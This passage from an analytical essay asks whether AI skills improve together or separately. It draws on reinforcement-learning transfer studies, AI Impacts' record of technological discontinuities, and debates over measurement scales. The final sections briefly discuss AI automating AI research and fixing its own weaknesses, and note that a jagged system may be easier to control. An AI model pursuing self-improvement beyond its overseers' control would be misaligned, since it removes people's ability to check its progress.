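The paper adds up these shares over all of training, giving larger steps more weight, and treats the total movement as a fixed budget. If one skill takes more of the budget, the minimum gain that the theory guarantees for the others falls.

Much of this trade-off comes from the definition, because shares always add up to 100%. Suppose one training step adds a point to mathematics and a point to coding, while another adds a point to mathematics only. Mathematics gains the same amount from both steps, but its share rises from 50% to 100% because coding gains nothing from the second.

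Whether skills compete depends on what Shu and Wei call coupling. Two skills have positive coupling if the parameter changes that improve one also tend to improve the other, and negative coupling if those changes make the other worse. The theory allows for both. With strong positive coupling, a developer could spend the whole budget on mathematics and improve coding too. The important question is therefore how skills are coupled in real models, which can't be determined by a theorem.

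Shu and Wei also claim to prove that concentrated training leads to uneven gains, but they overlook that skills may respond differently to training. If mathematics responds twice as strongly as coding, a model trained half as much on mathematics as on coding will improve equally at both.

The theory makes three testable predictions, which Shu and Wei do not present as results. How training is distributed across skills early on should predict later unevenness better than model size does. Making a model larger without broadening its training target should leave some unevenness. Adding a training target for a neglected skill should revive that skill.

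### What training one skill does to others

Researchers can best find out whether skills improve together by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Because they know exactly what training they added, they can distinguish a shared ability from many skills that developers trained separately, which they can't do from benchmark correlations.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with reinforcement learning. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained models on one category of automatically generated problems and tested them on others. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained models separately on mathematics, code and puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (2026) also trained models on two subjects in sequence to see whether the order mattered. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared tasks with right answers to open-ended conversation.

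| Trained on | Tested on | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Algebra | +21.8% | *REASONING GYM* |
| Games | "Cognition" problems | +13.1% | *REASONING GYM* |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | better | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
| Mathematics | Coding | often worse | *Can One Domain Help Others?* |
| Mathematics, science or logic | Puzzles | little or no gain | *When Domains Interact* |
| Science, then mathematics | Science | −12.9, compared with science alone | *When Domains Interact* |
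| Open-ended conversation | Mathematics and code | nearly as good as training on mathematics | *Where and What to Reward?* |

The top row is evidence against the view that skills are separate. Training on games made the models much better at algebra, even though the training included no algebra problems and the models did poorly at the games. *REASONING GYM* suggests that algebra and the games both require keeping track of several constraints at once.

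The drop of 12.9 is just as hard to reconcile with a single ability that improves every skill. But the model was trained on science first and mathematics afterwards, so it may have lost some of its science during the second stage. Mixing the two subjects might avoid much of the loss. Tsiokos saw something similar on a tiny scale, when a network that computed all five totals exactly stopped doing so after a single training step on the prediction task.

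The studies also disagree about whether training on mathematics helps models solve puzzles. They used different puzzles and training recipes, so both results may be right, and "puzzles" may be too broad a category. In *When Domains Interact*, models reached about 30% on the puzzle test after training on puzzles, while training on other subjects brought little or no improvement. Its explanation is that such puzzles are rare in the text that models first learn from, so other training has little to build on. If so, gains in one skill carry over to another more readily when the original data covered both, and uneven data would also make later progress uneven.

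Some of the effects may come from the format of a model's answers and have little to do with skill. *Can One Domain Help Others?* found that training on code had contrasting effects on base models, which have only learned to predict text, and on models that had already learned to follow instructions. After the code training, the base model sometimes formatted its answers to other kinds of questions inconsistently, and the scoring program could not find them. A lower score for this reason doesn't mean that the model has become worse at mathematics. Learning the right format could also account for part of an improvement in an unrelated subject. Models in *REASONING GYM* earned a small reward for using the right format, and their scores jumped early in training as they learned it.

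The method of training matters as well as the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested whether models with extra mathematics training also did better at science questions, coding, planning, conversation and following instructions. Models that learned mathematics by reinforcement learning usually transferred much more of their improvement to other tasks. Those that learned by copying worked solutions often got worse at tasks unrelated to mathematics. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does, while copying pulls it towards someone else's way of writing. Teaching the same skill could therefore make a model more general or more jagged, depending on the method.

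*Where and What to Reward?* bears most directly on Karpathy's explanation. It separately varied the training prompts and the source of the reward, which was either an automatic check or a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Models got better at mathematics and code almost regardless of the combination. Perhaps they already had much of the necessary ability from earlier training, and almost any reinforcement learning helped them use it. Open-ended conversation kept improving only with a reward model, and it improved more when the prompts were more open-ended. With an automatic check, the gains soon levelled off whatever the prompts were.

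This is evidence against the idea that enough training on mathematics and code will improve everything else. It also means that developers can make progress on open-ended tasks without a universal verifier, because they can use a reward model for training. But reward models learn from human preferences, and people can prefer a bad answer, as the graders did in the Boston Consulting Group experiment.

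This evidence suggests that gains from training are partly shared between skills, to a degree that depends on the pair of skills, the training method and the order of training. Skills are therefore not fully separate, but the sharing falls short of what a general technology in the strongest sense would need. The studies may be a poor guide to frontier models. *Where and What to Reward?*, for instance, used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and training runs of 20 to 27 GPU-hours, the work of one graphics processor for about a day. None of the five training studies was mainly about images, so they provide little evidence about visual perception, the most prominent weakness in other tests.

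### How long the unevenness might last

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, expect AI to stay jagged. They read earlier research as evidence that jaggedness is a structural property of current architectures and ways of scaling. They also suggest that training for specific goals, including with verifiable rewards, may make models more jagged, while more or different data in the first stage of training may make them less jagged. These are hypotheses, and the transfer studies support only parts of them. Even if jaggedness is a property of current architectures, future ones might not have it.

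Toner agrees that the unevenness could last, but partly for reasons outside the model. An event planner can do most of the job online but still benefits from walking through the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts in a machine shop, finds that they don't quite work, and tries again. An older colleague could advise him over a video call, which would make the advice a "cognitive" task that AI might do. But that advice draws on decades of handling equipment, and more training on text won't supply that experience.

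The best reply is that these are limits on what AI can see, touch and log in to, which companies can relax. Some laboratories already let machines mix materials and measure the results without a person. But each workplace may need its own cameras, robots and permissions. Toner expects a system built to handle Georgetown's grant administration to be of little use elsewhere. If that is typical, these gaps will close slowly and one at a time, even if the underlying models improve at everything.

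The main argument that AI's uneven skills are temporary is that AI will learn to fix its own weaknesses. Toner describes people who think that once AI can automate AI research, it will work on its remaining weaknesses until it has none. Morris and colleagues also say that a sufficiently advanced system might, by definition, be able to eliminate its own relative weaknesses. But if "sufficiently advanced" means able to learn any skill, this is true however AI develops, and it can't be used to predict when the weaknesses will disappear.

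An automated researcher would also need a way to tell whether a fix had worked. It could check in seconds whether it had learned to read clocks, but a business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and faster research doesn't shorten the wait. But people learn strategy from a handful of slow and ambiguous results, so such learning is possible. The obstacle may be how much feedback current training methods need, and a better method could remove it for many skills at once.

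Another argument that the unevenness is temporary is that AI has steadily matched or passed people at skills that once seemed out of reach, including recognising faces, producing language and some kinds of social reasoning. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) considers the common explanation that people are best at what evolution rewarded, while AI has different hardware and learns differently. That explanation would suggest that AI should remain weak at the things people evolved to do, which these gains contradict. Coey sees no reason why scientific judgment should be an exception. The argument is weaker for general vision, where models still miss details in photographs that people notice at a glance.

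Coey also thinks that the gap between the best and worst skills is growing, because the best keep improving while the worst remain below human level. These claims are compatible, because a model's weakest skill could eventually reach human level while its strongest skills were far beyond it. The model would then be more uneven than ever but make no mistakes that people would call stupid. So the predictions that embarrassing failures will end and that jaggedness will last could both be right. In Gans's model, too, serious errors become rare while their relative pattern never changes.

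Closing a gap may not be good evidence that AI is becoming more general, though. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* argues that developers might fix specific failures as soon as they read about them, so later success on the same tasks would be no evidence of progress towards AGI. Bhatia's puzzle shows why this worry is reasonable. If easy grids in the training data fixed the failure, the model would score perfectly on a test of easy grids and still be unable to play anything else.

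The worry is much weaker for tests that developers can't see in advance, such as the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games. Even narrow repairs would matter if they accumulated. If people had to search longer with each new model to find an easy task it failed, the unevenness would be fading in practice, whether the cause was one shared ability or thousands of separate fixes.

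## What the record of past technologies implies for an uneven AI

According to the argument from jaggedness, forecasters should treat each AI skill like an earlier technology, extending its trend and not expecting a large jump. This rule is based on the record of past technologies, which tracks one metric at a time. AI has many skills, so what the record implies for AI depends on whether those skills jump together.

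### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

The record isn't a random sample of technologies, because AI Impacts looked for cases of abrupt progress. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected around ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and a search for steep graphs in Google Images. They pursued those for which they could find usable data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, chess programs and deaths from syphilis. They excluded metrics that nobody cares about.

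They measured each jump in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / (earlier progress per year) − (years since the last value)

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that was at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, which is a discontinuity of 95 years. When a trend looked exponential, the researchers assumed steady percentage growth instead. They recorded jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. They called a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the new point surprising.

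| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last column. Averaged across the trends, the rate of large, robust jumps was about 0.1% a year. Ordinary metrics probably jump less often, since the researchers looked for jumps.

Even so, the record is less reassuring than AI Impacts' early claim that large jumps are extremely rare, which it made when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the group had finished the 38 trends, Katja Grace, one of the main researchers, wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. In an average trend, about 14% of all progress came from large, robust jumps.

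The record also suggests caution in extending trends. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducted electricity without resistance was rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. A forecaster who treated that discovery as a one-off and went back to the old rate would soon have made predictions that were far too low. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that someone should check, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

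### Why each jump belongs to one metric

Before 1858, messages between New York and London went by sea, and even the quickest crossing took over a week. The first transatlantic telegraph cable sent a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity equal to 2,085 years of progress in the speed of sending a short message. But the cable was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. It may therefore have brought no progress on a very similar metric, the speed of sending a long message.

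Nuclear weapons were an even larger jump. Pound for pound, the power of explosives relative to TNT rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945. That jump equals roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. As with the telegraph, another reasonable metric gives a different answer, since nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper for the same effect.

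Any technology can be measured in several ways. AI Impacts lists eight metrics that a new cotton gin might improve, from the cotton one worker can process in a day to the number of injuries. The choice of metric affects how many jumps a researcher will find. Sixteen of the trends tracked product features that are desirable but aren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and they had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Six trends is a very small sample, but if general capability is more like doing the whole job than like a single feature, it may jump less often than the record as a whole suggests.

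Some events moved several metrics at once. The Pyramid of Djoser was a jump in three measures of structure height, and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in the speed of both passengers and weapons. In each case, the metrics are so similar that they could hardly have moved separately. The nearest thing to a link between different areas is the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, which later laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable. That cable was another large jump, but Grace doubts that laying it required such a big ship. The record therefore provides almost no evidence about how often one advance causes jumps in many different abilities, which is what people expect of a general AI.

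### From one metric to a hundred

Suppose researchers track 100 AI skills, and each has a 1% chance per year of a large jump. That rate is ten times the average in the record and serves only to keep the numbers simple.

Suppose each of 100 skills has a 1% chance of jumping in any given year. If the skills are independent, at least one jumps in 63% of years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but the chance that more than half jump in the same year is about one in 10⁷³. If one shared driver controls all the skills, all 100 jump together in 1% of years and none jump in the other 99%.

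In the middle rows of this table, jumps are partially correlated: some come from shared events that lift every skill, and the rest affect one skill each. The results for these rows fall in between.

| Correlation between the skills' jumps | Years with at least one jump | Years in which most skills jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | practically none |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.9% |
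| 1 | 1% | 1% |

In every row, each skill still jumps in 1% of years, so someone who studied the skills one at a time, as AI Impacts studied technologies, would find the same base rate in all five cases. A base rate for single metrics therefore doesn't give a base rate for general capability.

Even the average correlation doesn't supply the missing information. Suppose the 100 skills form ten independent groups of ten, and skills in the same group always jump together. The average correlation between two skills is then about 0.09, almost the same as in the second row. Yet most skills would jump together only about once in five billion years, compared with once in a thousand years in the second row.

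It also matters how the skills are combined into a measure of general capability. If the measure is an average and one skill out of 100 jumps ahead by 100 years, the average moves ahead by only one year, which AI Impacts wouldn't record. Ten skills would have to make such jumps in the same year to produce a ten-year discontinuity, and if they are independent, that happens about once in 13 million years. This supports the idea that a collection of separate skills would progress smoothly overall.

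But many records track the best performer rather than the average, so a broad measure can change suddenly even when every narrow trend within it is smooth. For example, if the altitude of rockets rises steadily and quickly while the altitude of everything else rises slowly, the overall altitude record will turn sharply upwards when rockets take the lead. Grace gives this as a reason to doubt her intuition that broad trends should be smoother than narrow ones, so that the top speed of any vehicle jumps less than the top speed of Volkswagens.

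If AI skills improve separately, the record applies fairly directly to each of them. Forecasters should doubt that any particular skill will jump next year, but expect occasional jumps somewhere because there are so many skills. If the skills share a driver, the relevant rate is how often the driver itself jumps. AI Impacts' figure might still be a reasonable guess for that rate, but a jump in the driver would affect all the skills.

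Progress shared across many skills can still be gradual, as the broad gains across job tasks were. The high correlations between benchmark scores don't show that skills jump at the same time.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on lumpy progress

An older debate about AI concerned the size of each advance. Robin Hanson calls progress lumpy if it comes in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with a few bigger ones once in a while, so he doubted that one AI system would leap ahead of everyone else.

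Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, debated this with Hanson in the late 2000s. He later offered AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself, as evidence for his side. It played better than earlier programs without using the human knowledge of the game that they had relied on. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to mean that AI would have to progress slowly because it had to duplicate the work of human civilisation. AlphaGo Zero suggested that a general way of learning could make much of that work unnecessary.

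Hanson replied that one big advance shouldn't change anyone's estimates much, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence of how common big earthquakes are. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test using citations, which are spread across papers in much the same way in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning advanced in unusually large pieces, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers, and Hanson expected that they were not. He acknowledged that researchers might cite papers according to their rank within the field, which would make the pattern look the same however much better the top papers were, but he thought this unlikely.

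Small pieces of research can also add up to a large jump. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and none produced a nuclear explosion by itself. Even if Hanson is right about research, some metrics could stay at zero until the last piece is in place.

The size of an advance is also separate from its breadth. AlphaGo Zero was a large advance in one game, while a slightly better way of training language models might improve a hundred skills a little. If most AI research produces small, broad advances like the latter, Hanson is right that progress will be smooth, but it is wrong to argue from jaggedness that skills are separate.

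AI could also overtake people suddenly without a large discovery. Perhaps nearly all tasks depend on the same few abilities, such as learning from other people's knowledge, and require them at close to human level. AI would then do worse than people at almost everything until those abilities approached human level, and soon afterwards it would overtake people at many tasks, even though the abilities themselves had improved smoothly. Current models are evidence against a strong version of this argument, since they have far surpassed most people at some tasks but not at others. A weaker version could still hold for the remaining tasks.

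### Other reasons to expect a jump in AI

AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments that AI is more likely than other technologies to progress discontinuously. Two of them concern whether abilities improve together. One is that people are far more successful than other apes, though little evolutionary time separates them, so a small change in the brain may have brought many abilities. AI Impacts replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the things people are now good at, and that these abilities might have developed more gradually if it had been. Human success may also come less from individual intelligence than from language, which lets groups share what they learn.

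The other is the argument that intelligence may be a single algorithm. Even if it is, progress need not come in a jump. If deep learning already is that algorithm, what remains is mostly adding hardware, and all skills could improve together gradually. This fits the finding that larger models tend to score higher on most benchmarks.

Some of the other arguments don't depend on generality. One is that a company that has built an advanced AI system can cheaply run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts points out that this is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse audio player.

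AI Impacts suggests that measures of economic value should be smoother than technical ones, though it isn't sure how well the evidence supports this theory. It is responding to the argument that smooth technical progress could cross a threshold beyond which a system is suddenly far more valuable. Its example is an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to build it. Bullet speed might jump, but the gun would also cost far more, so buyers would see no great jump in value for money.

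AI Impacts also doubted that uneven skills would cause a sudden change once machines were good enough to replace people, but its own finished record contains a good example of such a change. Early planes were jagged too, because their speed was competitive before their range was. In 1903 the Wright Flyer could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed that the fastest ocean liner reached in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. By the time planes had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, and the first non-stop crossing was a 351-year discontinuity in the speed of carrying weapons across the ocean.

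The first intercontinental missile did the same in 1957, with a discontinuity of about 500 years. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to get across was bound to be far faster than any plane. So in two of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps, a technology's strongest ability was already far ahead when its weakest one became good enough.

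Grace notes that people could have predicted the missile jump by watching the speed of rockets. The equivalent for AI would be to track each skill a job requires. Someone who tracked only how much of the job AI had done so far might see almost no progress until AI gained the last missing skill. Extending the trend for each skill is therefore good advice even if a jump is coming, but that doesn't mean a jump is unlikely.

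The record also leaves out metrics that start at zero. When a company sells the first scooter of a new brand, the number of those scooters rises from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress. A new kind of AI might likewise have an ability that no earlier technology had. AI Impacts thinks that any important ability of this kind would also change an older, broader metric, such as how well people can turn resources into profit.

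AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing, but it said what would change its mind. For the single-algorithm argument, it would want strong reason to think intelligence is an unusually simple invention, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

### Why the size of a jump depends on the scale

All this assumes that we can measure how large a jump in AI is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that nobody can do this for general capability. Measuring the size of an improvement requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount. Degrees Celsius have this property, but test scores usually don't. A student who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who gets 4, but isn't 50% better. Lizka (2026) similarly warns in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that the slopes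 and turning points of benchmark graphs mean little unless the scores have natural units.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, has a natural unit. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to 1.3 doublings, while going from one minute to 293 takes more than eight. Lewis finds the comparison in minutes absurd as an account of capability. The usual graph of time horizons curves steeply upwards and that of Epoch AI's index rises in a nearly straight line, but Lewis considers them essentially the same picture on different scales.

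AI Impacts measures jumps in years, but the result still depends on the scale, because someone has to decide how the old trend would have continued. Using the rounded figures for explosives, steady percentage growth would have taken about 5,600 years to get from 2 to 4,500 (or about 7,000 using AI Impacts' fuller data). If the figure had risen by the same amount each year, the jump would be about three million years. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of ships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerates faster and fits the earlier data for warships well.

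Another difficulty is that benchmarks have a maximum score. If models improved from 20% to 30% on a test last year and reached 100% tomorrow, the method would count the jump as only seven years of progress. If scores on a test have been rising quickly, the method can't show a large discontinuity, however much the underlying ability improves.

A change in the test can also look like faster progress. METR's tasks include many short software actions and many longer tasks, which are often chains of smaller steps. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%, so the same improvement looks much bigger on the longer tasks. Lewis suggests this could explain why progress on METR's measure appeared to speed up in 2024, and that new reasoning benchmarks could have had a similar effect on Epoch AI's index. Lewis calls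 the evidence for this effect on the index far from conclusive, since the data would look similar if progress really had sped up.

No choice of what to measure is neutral either. The abilities that best separate strong models from weak ones differ slightly from those that best separate people, so a jump in general capability as defined for models could be smaller by human standards. Lewis thinks economic measures may be the least bad summary, because they concern things people already care about. The price someone will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is.

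This objection weakens confident claims on both sides. Anyone who predicts that general capability will or won't jump needs to say on what scale. Forecasts about particular quantities, such as unemployment or the cost of writing software, avoid most of the problem.

### Uneven systems that are good at AI research

A system doesn't need to be general to start the feedback loop described earlier, in which better AI speeds up AI research. AI Impacts notes that such a loop would look much like a discontinuity if the pace increased quickly enough, though strictly it isn't one, because each step is only a little faster than the last. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest watching for unusual strength in coding and other research skills, or in learning how to acquire new abilities.

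A jagged system could be useful for machine learning research. Earlier research found that writing and running the software for experiments is a major bottleneck in the field. A model that was good at engineering could relieve it even if it had few original ideas. Another model might be unusually good at scheduling experiments and making code run efficiently, which would let researchers do more with the same chips.

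The reply is that research also requires skills the system lacks, and these may hold everything back. If an AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual pace, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work the AI can do | If it is 10 times as fast | If it is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
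| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |

In the top row, making the AI ten times faster hardly helps, because people must still do the other half of the work. Letting it do more kinds of work helps much more. Morris and colleagues likewise say that the gains depend on whether a model's strengths match the real bottlenecks, and that a model probably needs some minimum of memory and planning to have much effect. A very jagged system may also be easier to control, since it would depend on people to fill its gaps.

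The formula is too pessimistic if researchers change how they work. With cheap, fast coding, they might try a hundred mediocre ideas instead of working out which one is best, so they would need less of the judgment the AI lacks. The formula can also be too optimistic, because faster coding doesn't shorten the time experiments take to run. Much would depend on whether the system could help fix its own weak skills. If it could, it would be able to do a growing share of the work, and the bottleneck would shrink. If its remaining weaknesses were in skills like choosing promising questions, for which nobody knows how to provide a good training signal, research could become several times faster and then stay at that speed until people solved the problem themselves.
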